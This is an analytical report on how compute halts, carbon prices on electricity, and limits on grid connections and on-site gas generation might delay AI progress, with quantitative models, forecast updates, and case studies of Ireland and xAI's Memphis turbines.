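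In 2029, when a halt would begin, the automated coder is only about 1.2 years away. Algorithmic progress hardly slows in that time, so developers lose little more than the half of their progress that came from training compute, and the wait grows from 1.2 years to 2.2. Another modeller, who borrowed the AI Futures Project's treatment of software, found the same pattern in a study of military strikes on AI data centres. Destroying 90% of the leading developer's compute and attacking the supply chain would delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years if done now, but by only six months if done just before the system finished training.

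Others expect less from a halt, even an early one. One sceptic argues that existing chips are enough to produce AI that is overwhelmingly superhuman in most respects, and guesses that ending all processor production worldwide would multiply the remaining time by between 1.3 and 3.

### When AI does the research

The 2030 baseline in those runs is out of date. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group also changed its method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers' work, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

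A bigger change followed in November, when METR published a study of research at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

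Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

The AI Futures Project still took the findings seriously. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In the most aggressive version of their model less than three months earlier, an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from METR's study had a chance of under 4%. This is a reason to be cautious about the model's other outputs,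 including the nine-year delay.

If the new forecast is right, a halt at the start of 2027 would come a year or less before AI takes over much of the research. It would then be more like the 2029 case in the table, with a delay to the first milestone closer to one year than to nine. Energy policies that take several years to affect construction would come too late to delay that milestone, though they could still slow progress after it.

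The study also bears on whether compute limits research. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that Anthropic has already roughly doubled its speed by adding AI labour, without running short of compute for experiments. That rules out the strongest claims about compute as a bottleneck, including one in the basic model of Whitfill and colleagues. Davidson thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, so researchers who could not increase the scale would never find them. In the AI Futures Model, no amount of extra coding labour can raise research effort more than 15-fold if experiment compute is fixed.

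However, AIs that do research also need compute. If a company has automated its research, a compute shortage would leave it with fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments, so the shortage could eventually hurt it more than it would hurt a company whose staff are mostly human.

### A tenfold cut

A cut in compute is more severe than a halt because it takes away machines that developers are already using. A 2026 extension of the AI Futures Model estimates that a company that lost 90% of its research compute would progress about six times more slowly (80% interval 3.5 to 8) than one whose compute had only stopped growing. The loss is assumed to fall equally on experiments, automated researchers and training. This slowdown is in addition to the effect of a halt.

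The overall slowdown is less than tenfold partly because the company keeps the models it has already trained and can continue to improve them. The calculation treats capability as a running total. Each year adds that year's training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Immediately after the cut, progress is ten times slower because each year adds a tenth as much. It then speeds up somewhat as algorithms improve.

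We can find where progress settles by comparing the two companies when they reach the same level of capability. The slowdown is *N*. The company with less compute gets there later and has had more time to improve its algorithms, so its algorithms are better by some factor *m*.

- It trains with a tenth of the compute but with algorithms *m* times as efficient, so it progresses 10/*m* times more slowly. That gives *N* = 10/*m*.
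- With compute fixed, capability can keep growing only as fast as the algorithms improve, so these must also be improving *N* times more slowly. Research effort has fallen by a factor *r*, and better algorithms are harder to improve further, by a factor of *m*ᵝ. That gives *N* = *rm*ᵝ.

Replacing *m* with 10/*N* in the second equation gives *N*¹⁺ᵝ = *r* · 10ᵝ, or

*N* = (*r* · 10ᵝ)^(1/(1 + β)).

The forecasters' interviews and surveys of AI researchers suggest that ten times the experiment compute yields about 2.5 times the research effort, so *r* is about 2.5. If β is 1.7, *N* is 6.0, and the company needs algorithms about 1.7 times as good to reach the same capability. If ideas did not get harder to find, β would be zero and progress would be only 2.5 times slower. If they got harder to find extremely quickly, better algorithms could hardly compensate for the lost compute, and progress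 would be almost ten times slower.

The figures Whitfill and colleagues use when they add staff to their model lead to a similar result. With an *r* of 2.5, they imply a β of about 1.3 and a slowdown of 5.4. But nobody knows β well. With *r* held at 2.5, the interval from 3.5 to 8 corresponds to β from 0.3 to 5.2. Most of the uncertainty in the published estimate comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving today.

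The date of the cut also matters, though much less than the date of a halt. If the cut comes two years before the automated coder, the median falls to about five. The estimate may be slightly low because it assumes that a company never has to train a new model from scratch, which would take far longer with a tenth of the compute.

The same formula applies to smaller losses if research effort responds to them in the same proportion. With *r* at 2.5 for a tenfold cut and β at 1.7, losing half of all research compute makes progress 1.7 times slower. Losing a tenth makes it about 8.5% slower, so twelve months of progress takes thirteen. Losses of that size are much closer to what an energy policy might cause.

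### A single loss and slower growth

In practice compute keeps growing, so a one-time loss costs a developer a fixed amount of time, while slower growth costs more the longer it lasts. The table shows the delay to milestones that would otherwise be one, two and four years away. It assumes that compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and that capability eventually falls behind by as much time as compute does:

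| | 1 year away | 2 years away | 4 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time loss of 10% | 1.4 months | 1.4 months | 1.4 months |
| One-time loss of 90% | 2.5 years | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Growth rate cut by a tenth | 1.3 months | 2.7 months | 5.3 months |
| Growth rate halved | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |

Halving the growth rate here means going from 2.5-fold to about 1.6-fold a year, which doubles the time to every later milestone. Cutting the rate by a tenth lowers it to 2.3-fold. Over the first year, this delays progress about as much as a one-time loss of a tenth of all compute, and over four years it delays progress almost four times as much. A moratorium that stops a few projects and then expires is like the one-time loss, while a lasting shortage of power connections is like the slower growth if developers can't get around it.

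Growth in compute may slow even without policies to limit it. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and having a finished AI model. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A new data centre usually takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. Compute investments of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, each of which would take four to five years to build.

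Lead times slow growth because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold expansion, see whether it makes money, and then decide about the next. OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in 2025. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

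A permit rule could lower the growth rate in the same way. At 2.2-fold growth a year, a tenfold expansion takes 2.9 years. If permits added a year to each such step, it would take 3.9 years, and growth would fall to 1.8-fold a year. But developers can apply for permits before they have the money, or start the next step before the last one has paid off, and then the extra year is added only once. The extra year might also cause no delay if it overlaps with another wait. For example, a data centre that is waiting a year for chips loses no time if its power connection also takes a year.

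The slowdown Epoch AI predicted has not clearly begun at the largest sites, where record computing capacity was still doubling every seven months in June 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, which concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first thing to stop compute from growing. This weakens the argument about cautious investors, but the time needed to build power plants and chip factories could still slow growth. Energy policy can make at least the power plants take longer to build.

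### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers are a rare real-world example of what happens when compute is short. In mid-2025 the United States had about five times as much AI computing capacity as China. The gap between the two countries' largest data centres is wider. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. The record capacity for a single data centre has been doubling every seven months, which puts Horinger about 27 months behind, roughly level with the record when the first Colossus opened in August 2024.

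In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, if Chinese and American compute grow at the same rate, China stays behind by a constant amount of time. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, having a fifth of America's compute puts China about 21 months behind. The best Chinese models are only some months behind the best American ones, so a shortage of compute appears to delay progress less than the model predicts.

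This comparison is imperfect for several reasons. Chinese developers can learn from published methods, including algorithms that American companies discovered with far more experiment compute. They can also train their models on stronger models' answers, which copies part of a capability without repeating the research behind it. National compute totals are a poor guide to what the leading companies have, because a country with less compute can concentrate a larger share of it in a few developers. Export controls are also not the only cause of the deficit, since American companies spend more.

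Chinese developers probably also have more compute than official sales account for. Bloomberg reported that at least two data centres in China contain Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which the United States had not approved for export there (cited in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026). The sites are linked to Megaspeed, a company now on an American blacklist. Other developers have used chips in data centres outside China.

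Most of these explanations depend on someone else being ahead. In a worldwide shortage, nobody would have a stronger model to copy or a larger laboratory's methods to read, so the delay would probably be longer than China's lag. But if the United States restricted its data centres and China did not, American developers could follow Chinese advances as Chinese developers now follow American ones, and the world would reach dangerous systems sooner than the American loss of compute alone would suggest.

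Closing the loopholes would be a better test. In November 2026 Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, after the United States tightened its rules to limit Chinese use of data centres abroad. If China's compute then falls further behind but its models do not, copying and published methods probably explain more of the short lag than smuggled or rented chips do.

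## A carbon price on electricity

A carbon price charges whoever burns fossil fuel for each tonne of carbon dioxide they release. Some governments tax emissions. Others issue a limited number of allowances and let companies trade them, so the price depends on demand. The European Union does this and requires companies to have one allowance for every tonne, as The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026) explains.

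A carbon price affects AI developers mostly through their electricity bills. Power stations pay for their emissions and pass the cost on to customers. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand, often a gas plant, sets the price for all the others. A carbon price can therefore raise the price of electricity from wind farms too, even though they emit nothing. A developer that burns gas at its own data centre pays the carbon price directly if the rules cover generators of that size.

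### From a tonne of carbon to an hour of chip use

Burning natural gas releases about 0.18 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of heat. American combined-cycle plants, which use the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, turn about 45% of the heat into electricity, so they emit about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour of electricity. Simple turbines, which are common at data centres that generate their own power, convert around 35% and emit about 0.5 tonnes. Coal plants emit about one tonne.

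At $100 a tonne, gas power costs an extra $40 per megawatt-hour. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. Generating that much electricity from gas produces about 350,000 tonnes of emissions, for a charge of $35 million. With simple turbines, the charge would be about $45 million.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a new site of this size would earn nearly $200 million a month. The year's carbon charge would be about 1.5% of annual revenue, or about five days' worth. The paper assumes that Nvidia's GB200 chip rents for $10 an hour, so about 15 cents of that would go on carbon.

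Most real carbon prices are lower than $100. European allowances mostly traded between about €60 and €85 in 2025, or roughly $65 to $100. In the United States, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) limits emissions from power plants in 11 states (Moritz, 2026, *What changes to a regional cap-and-trade program mean for CT*). Its September 2026 auction settled at $37.65 per short ton (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026, *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion*), or about $41.50 per metric tonne. At that price, the 100-megawatt site would pay $14.5 million a year. Allowances in California's separate market sold for less than $30 in 2025. Texas and Tennessee, which have some of the largest AI data centres, have no carbon price.

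AI companies' spending is also large compared with the carbon markets. The EU's auctions of carbon allowances raised €43.2 billion from power stations, factories and airlines in 2025, according to Silva (2026), in *EU industrial emissions decreased by 3.3%*. That is less than a tenth of the roughly $670 billion that America's biggest technology companies plan to spend on computing clusters in 2026.

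### Power prices against delays, taxes and tariffs

The revenue estimate comes from a financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, built to study what makes a country attractive for data centres. They model a 100-megawatt site in each of ten countries over twelve years. The owner is a large technology company that pays with its own cash, replaces the chips every four years and sells 70% of the available chip hours, at prices that fall as the chips age. The estimate gives equal weight to a version in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs on its own gas generators until the connection is ready. The model discounts future income by 6% a year.

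The American site is worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then change one condition at a time:

| Change | Lifetime value lost |
|---|---|
| Site opens a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Site opens three months late | $178 million |
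| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Companies can no longer deduct equipment costs upfront | $61 million |
| Natural gas price doubles | $20 million |

American industrial users paid roughly $80 per megawatt-hour for electricity in 2025, so a carbon price of $100 a tonne would raise their electricity price by about half. In the model, that increase costs the site $221 million, or 2.2% of its value, which is about as much as it would lose by opening less than four months late. The carbon price would have to be about $250 a tonne to cost as much as a one-year delay. At RGGI's price, the loss is about $90 million.

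The figure in the last row of the table is surprisingly small. American buyers paid about $12 for a megawatt-hour of heat from gas in 2025, and a carbon price of $100 would add $18. For a site with its own turbines, that is equivalent to a 150% rise in the price of fuel. In the model, this would cost only about $30 million, because the site burns its own gas only until it is connected to the grid. A site that relied on gas permanently would lose far more.

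A year's delay may cost a frontier developer more than the model's $543 million. Postponing $10 billion of value by one year at a 6% discount rate reduces its present value by $566 million, so the model's estimate seems to include little or nothing for customers lost to a faster rival, or for research the developer would have done on the missing chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention both as reasons for companies to hurry. One Wall Street analyst told them that anyone with power for chips will find demand, "whatever the power costs".

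The dollar figures are rough because much of the relevant data is private, and revenue is harder to estimate than costs. The model also assumes that each new generation of chips will be about as profitable as the last, because chips are improving in computation per watt and computation per dollar at similar rates. If either rate is wrong by a few percentage points, the results change a lot. The site is a tenth the size of the largest clusters of early 2026, but this probably matters less because most costs grow in proportion to size.

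### Why chips cost so much more than power

Other research also supports the model's finding that power is a minor cost. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research estimating that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the cost of building an AI data centre. Owners replace this equipment every three to six years because it wears out or becomes obsolete. New Street Research, an investment research firm, estimates that the equipment's yearly depreciation is about seven times the electricity bill.

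At $80 per megawatt-hour, the 100-megawatt site spends about $70 million a year on electricity. Seven times that is $490 million for equipment. A carbon charge of $35 million therefore adds about 6% to the combined cost. (It is a smaller share of revenue because new chips rent for much more than they cost to own and run.)

Better chips don't change electricity's share of the cost much. They use less electricity for each calculation, which lowers the carbon charge, but they also reduce the chip cost of each calculation. If electricity use and chip cost per calculation keep falling at similar rates, electricity will remain about an eighth of the combined cost of chips and electricity.

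### What carbon price would slow AI?

For a rough estimate of the delay these costs would cause, suppose that every AI developer in the world runs on gas power, pays the full charge and has a fixed budget, so that a 6% rise in cost means about 6% less compute. Suppose also that compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year.

| Carbon price per tonne | Added cost per megawatt-hour | Compute lost | Delay in compute |
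|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $16 | 2% | 10 days |
| $100 | $40 | 6% | 3.5 weeks |
| $200 | $80 | 11% | 7 weeks |
| $500 | $200 | 24% | 3.5 months |
| $1,600 | $640 | 50% | 9 months |

Nearly all of these assumptions exaggerate the effect. No carbon price covers the whole world, and much of data centres' electricity does not come from gas. The calculation also leaves out the cost of buildings and staff, so it overstates electricity's share of the total.

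The fixed budget is the least realistic assumption. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, its budget grows by 6% in about 16 days. If investors are willing to fund a fourfold expansion, a developer can probably persuade them to fund it at a slightly higher price.

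A constant carbon price also causes only a one-time loss, so the delay doesn't grow. To cut the growth rate of compute by a tenth, the price would have to keep rising. It would have to rise by about $150 in the first year and reach about $700 by the fourth.

Prices that high are politically unlikely. Canary Media's *Is it time to rethink the Northeast's cap-and-trade system?* describes doubts about whether RGGI, whose price is far lower, is still worth keeping as power bills rise. In Europe, negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2026 to set aside about 121 million free allowances for energy-intensive industries that might otherwise move to countries with weaker climate rules.

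If the number of allowances is fixed, AI can raise the carbon price, because more data centres running on gas power means more demand for allowances. The price rises until somebody emits less. As with a general limit on electricity, other users would probably cut back before AI companies did.

### The falling cost of AI

Customers of AI services would hardly notice a carbon price, because the services are getting cheaper so quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cost of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, the cheapest model that could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions was an OpenAI model that cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months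 later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

At that pace, the decline offsets a 6% rise in cost in about nine days. The pace was 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. It slows with time after a level of performance is first reached, to 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year. Even a fivefold annual fall would offset the 6% in two weeks.

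Prices measured on tests may also fall faster than the cost of useful work. A commenter on Roodman and Bye's article argued that real tasks need retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and that these costs fall more slowly. Another asked how much of the decline came from investors covering AI companies' losses. Neither objection is likely to matter here, because even a much slower decline would more than offset a one-time rise of a few per cent.

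Unlike a customer, a frontier developer uses every efficiency gain to build something more capable, rather than to get last year's capability at a lower price. If a carbon price leaves it with 6% less compute, it is still behind where it would have been, however cheap its older models have become. The falling cost of AI is therefore good evidence that a carbon price would not reduce demand from users, but it is little evidence about the effect on the pace of research.

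### If AI revenue disappoints

All of these comparisons understate the burden on AI companies if today's revenue doesn't last. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that power costs matter more when data centres are less profitable. They expect the site's monthly revenue to fall from nearly $200 million into the tens of millions before its owner replaces the chips. If revenue fell to $30 million a month, the carbon charge would be about 10% of revenue instead of 1.5%.

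Even so, the owner would have little reason to switch the chips off. It has already paid for them, so it would keep them running as long as they earn more than they cost to run. Electricity alone costs the site about $6 million a month, and a carbon price of $100 would raise this to about $9 million. The charge would make owners retire old chips somewhat sooner, and if they installed new ones on the same power connection, each site would end up with more compute.

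New sites are more exposed, because nobody has bought the chips yet. In the model, 5% more revenue makes a new site worth 8.5% more. If the same ratio holds for falls in revenue, including large ones, revenue could be 59% below expectations before the site was worth nothing. With a carbon price of $100, the limit would be 57.5%. The carbon price would therefore stop only those new sites whose expected revenue fell by between 57.5% and 59%. A company that builds with borrowed money might give up after a much smaller shortfall, but the missing revenue would still do far more to stop it than the carbon price.

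A slump in AI revenue could slow the growth of compute a great deal, with or without a climate policy. A carbon price would then slow it slightly more, when AI was already advancing more slowly than expected.

### Avoiding the charge

Developers can reduce their carbon charge by using more efficient chips, but they already have strong reasons to do that. Where power is scarce, a chip that does more computation per watt brings in more revenue from the same grid connection, and the extra revenue is far greater than the saving on the carbon charge.

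Developers can also move to places without a carbon price. The EU has one of the highest carbon prices of any large economy but less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. The United States has about 75%, and most of the country has no carbon price. A developer choosing a new American site can avoid RGGI by building in Texas, where grid connections are also faster. The carbon price would rarely be the main reason for choosing a site. Companies still plan large data centres in the United Kingdom, where industrial electricity costs about three times as much as in the United States, a gap several times larger than the $40 per megawatt-hour in the example.

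Cleaner power limits how much a carbon price can delay AI. Suppose a developer can get reliable power from solar panels and batteries for $60 per megawatt-hour more than gas power. Once the carbon price passes $150 a tonne, gas power would cost more than solar and batteries, so the developer would switch and pay no carbon charge. At $500 a tonne, its power would cost an extra $60 per megawatt-hour instead of $200, and the delay in the table would shrink from three and a half months to about five weeks. Google, for example, is already building a data centre cluster in Minnesota with 1.9 gigawatts of wind, solar and battery storage alongside it.

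RGGI lowers the ceiling a little further, because its member states spend auction revenue on clean energy and efficiency, which leaves more electricity for data centres and other users. A very high carbon price could hold AI back for longer only if clean power were hard to get at any price. Solar farms need a lot of land and permits, and new power plants of every kind can wait years for a grid connection.

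## Limits on new power supply: grid connections, clean-power rules and on-site gas

Unlike a carbon price, limits on power plants and grid connections can make a developer wait years for electricity, no matter how much it offers to pay. Developers use the term "time to power" for the time between a project's approval and when its chips start running. They usually care more about this than about the price of electricity, because opening a year late costs a site more than a doubled electricity bill.

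### How a data centre gets power

A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and power plants could serve the site in the busiest hours of the year. If they couldn't, someone has to build a substation, order transformers or put up a new transmission line. New power plants wait in a separate queue before they can sell electricity. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the typical American plant that opened in 2023 had applied to connect almost five years earlier.

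A data centre usually takes one to two years to build. *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), shows waits of up to about six years for items such as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. In May 2025, Energy Central reported that every major maker of gas turbines had a backlog until at least 2029.

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, could grow to 20 buildings, but The Information reported that the grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines opened several years later. The first eight need about 1.2 gigawatts, so the other twelve would need about 1.8, enough to run some 900,000 H100 equivalents. Transformers were also so scarce that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own.

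Climate and environmental rules affect this process in several places. Emission limits influence which power plants open and close. Air permits determine whether a developer may run its own turbines, and environmental reviews can delay transmission lines. Some regulators also require data centres to bring clean supply with them. Even without a climate rule, utilities increasingly want large customers to arrive with their own power or a firm contract for it, according to the University of Houston.

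These waits can overlap, so an air permit that takes six months adds no delay if the turbine won't arrive for four years, but it adds six months if the turbine is already on site.

### The power available by 2030

In November 2026 the IEA projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, double the current level. The projection is based on governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Natural gas is expected to supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centres, and coal nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewable sources would meet about 70% of data centres' needs (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).

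The agency also counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts (Morales 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). At today's efficiency, that much power would run 25 million H100 equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

These projections imply a limit on how fast compute can grow. In April the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* put total use in 2030 slightly lower, at 950 terawatt-hours, and projected that AI-focused data centres would triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. If hardware also becomes 40% more efficient each year, compute can grow about 1.75-fold a year, whereas the supply of new chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. After four years at the lower rate, developers would have as much compute as the higher rate would have given them about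 a year and a half earlier.

Climate policy would account for only a small part of that gap. The bottlenecks the IEA lists include shortages of memory and chip packaging, and most of the energy bottlenecks come from factories at full capacity and slow construction. The projection may also be too low, since AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, twice the average annual growth rate the IEA expects to 2030.

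### Ireland

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, according to the Central Statistics Office. Most of them are around Dublin, where the grid was running out of capacity. In November 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to judge new applications by their location, whether the site could bring its own generation or storage, and whether it could cut its use when supply was short. The regulator had decided against a ban, but EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, then indicated that new sites in the Dublin area were unlikely to get a connection before 2028.

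Data centres' electricity use kept rising anyway, from about 4 terawatt-hours in 2021 to about 7 in 2024, when it made up 22% of the national total. Companies that already had connection contracts could keep adding servers to their buildings. Those without one had to wait about six years or build elsewhere. Some developers hoped to generate their own power using gas from the network, but the government discouraged this because of the emissions.

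In December 2025 the regulator replaced this arrangement with a policy that lets new data centres connect to the grid again if they meet certain conditions. A new data centre must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, that matches the capacity it requests. Within six years of connecting, it must also meet at least 80% of its yearly consumption with new renewable generation in Ireland.

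The six years make the clean-power condition much less of an obstacle to AI than it sounds. A developer can start running chips and add the wind farm later, probably after replacing those first chips. The requirement for matching generation is more likely to cause delay, because developers must meet it at the start and gas turbines are hard to get. Large batteries may be quicker to get, though they run down in a few hours.

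Neither version of the policy has had much effect on world compute. Even if the 2021 restriction kept out a gigawatt of AI data centres and none of them were built elsewhere, the world would have lost about a thirtieth of its AI power capacity as of late 2025, a delay of just under two weeks. A gigawatt is more than all Irish data centres drew on average in 2024. In practice, developers could build in other countries, and Irish data centres mostly serve ordinary cloud customers, so the delay to frontier AI was probably close to zero.

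### The turbines near Memphis

In 2024 xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus 1. Its first 100,000 H100 chips needed about 140 megawatts, but the local utility could supply only around 50 that summer. The company brought in gas turbines on trailers to cover the difference, which let it get the site running in 122 days. A substation able to deliver 150 megawatts from the grid opened in May 2025.

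American law normally requires a permit to build a large source of air pollution. The county health department treated the turbines as temporary equipment, which it considered exempt for up to 364 days. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, disagreed. In spring 2025 it published aerial photographs of 35 turbines with about 420 megawatts of combined capacity. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls. Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers which found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that aggravates respiratory disease, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines were installed.

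xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit covering 15 turbines. The county granted it in July, for 247 megawatts, with an expiry date in January 2027.

We estimate that the exemption let xAI start about 64,000 of its first 100,000 chips three months earlier than if it had needed a permit. With 50 megawatts from the grid, xAI could have run only about 36,000 chips in September 2024. The turbines let it run the rest about eight months before the substation opened. If the county had required a permit, and had taken the same six months to process an application filed when xAI announced the site in June 2024, the 64,000 chips would have started around December.

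That would have hurt a young company trying to catch up with OpenAI, but 64,000 chips were only about 1% of all AI compute at the end of 2024. Without them, the world's AI compute would have been about four days behind, and only until the substation opened.

The company then built Colossus 2, also in Memphis, but put turbines for it just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Regulators there also let temporary turbines run without a permit. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made clear in a new rule that turbines like these don't qualify for the exemption for mobile engines. By March Mississippi had approved a permit for 41 turbines, with a capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, went to court over the turbines that had run without a permit.

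None of this visibly held back computing capacity. The two sites together had about 550,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and by May 2026 xAI was aiming for 1.4 million at Colossus 2 alone. It had also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Strict enforcement in 2024 could have delayed a frontier developer by months. But local officials decided how strictly to read the rules, in places that wanted the investment, and they were thinking about air quality rather than the pace of AI.

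### Will power hold AI back?

Many analysts think electricity is already the main limit on American AI. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that the spare capacity on American grids, after peak demand and required reserves, is close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. PJM, the largest American grid, failed in 2025 to buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* in Works in Progress.

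Epoch AI took the opposite view in December 2025, arguing in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Chips cost so much more than electricity that developers can afford expensive ways around grid limits, mainly on-site gas, solar power with batteries, and flexible power use.

The evidence on on-site gas is mixed. Turbines break down and an AI data centre's load swings sharply, so the IEA estimates that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. Only about a fifth of on-site gas projects in the United States had started clearing land or building by early 2026. With turbines also in short supply, the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster at scale. 404 Media similarly says that filling a warehouse with chips is easy, but building the power plants and lines to run them takes years.

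Even so, the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. After allowing for the extra turbines, that capacity would serve about 9 to 21 gigawatts of demand. If the world's AI data centres triple from 30 gigawatts to 90, a strict climate rule banning on-site gas would remove roughly 10% to 23% of their power, assuming developers found no substitute. At the slower growth rate implied by the IEA's projection, the ban would put compute two to six months behind by 2030.

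That is more delay than any realistic carbon price would cause, but developers would find substitutes, such as flexible power use. Grid operators must be able to meet demand in the hottest and coldest hours of the year, which leaves much of their equipment idle the rest of the time. American coal plants and combined-cycle gas plants ran at only 50% to 55% of their capacity on average over the past decade, according to S&P Global. A customer that cuts its use during the worst hours can therefore connect without requiring a new plant.

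A Duke University study, described by Mother Jones (2025), estimated that the existing US grid could take on nearly 100 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.5%, in planned reductions averaging less than three hours. With cuts of 0.25%, it could take on 76 gigawatts. A developer that lost 0.5% of its compute would fall behind by about two days a year, but might get its grid connection years earlier.

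As Ostrovsky says, data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Shutting down part of a large training run and restarting it is technically awkward, and owners dislike leaving expensive chips idle. The Duke estimate also covers only whether there is enough generation, not whether there are lines to carry the power to a particular site. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that America has the electricity and the real difficulty is getting it to the data centres.

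On balance, Epoch AI's view has held up better so far. Difficulty getting power has delayed some sites and pushed developers towards dirtier fuel, but the record for power at a single site has kept doubling every ten months. That could change if SemiAnalysis is right about 2027. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which the IEA expects to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027.

Epoch AI's argument depends on the alternatives remaining legal. A government that restricted grid connections, on-site gas and large solar farms together would leave developers with few ways to buy more power. Climate policy has no reason to do this, because it generally favours solar farms, batteries and flexible use.

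### Climate policies that speed AI

Climate policy adds to the electricity supply as well as restricting it. Renewables and nuclear could provide half of the world's power by 2030, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, with renewable output growing by about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. Data centres' consumption is growing by about a tenth of that. Not all renewable power goes where data centres are, but without it they would compete with everyone else for the output of far fewer power plants.

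Technology companies are already among the largest customers for this kind of supply. They made around 40% of all corporate power purchases, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Straus cites Microsoft's deal to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as an example of a company bringing its own capacity. The reactor would supply about 835 megawatts, enough to run over 400,000 H100 equivalents. Tax credits for nuclear power in the 2022 climate law helped make the restart worthwhile.

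Transmission lines may matter even more. Climate campaigners want new ones to carry wind and solar power to cities, and developers want them to reach sites like Abilene. A law that made line approvals two years faster would help both groups.

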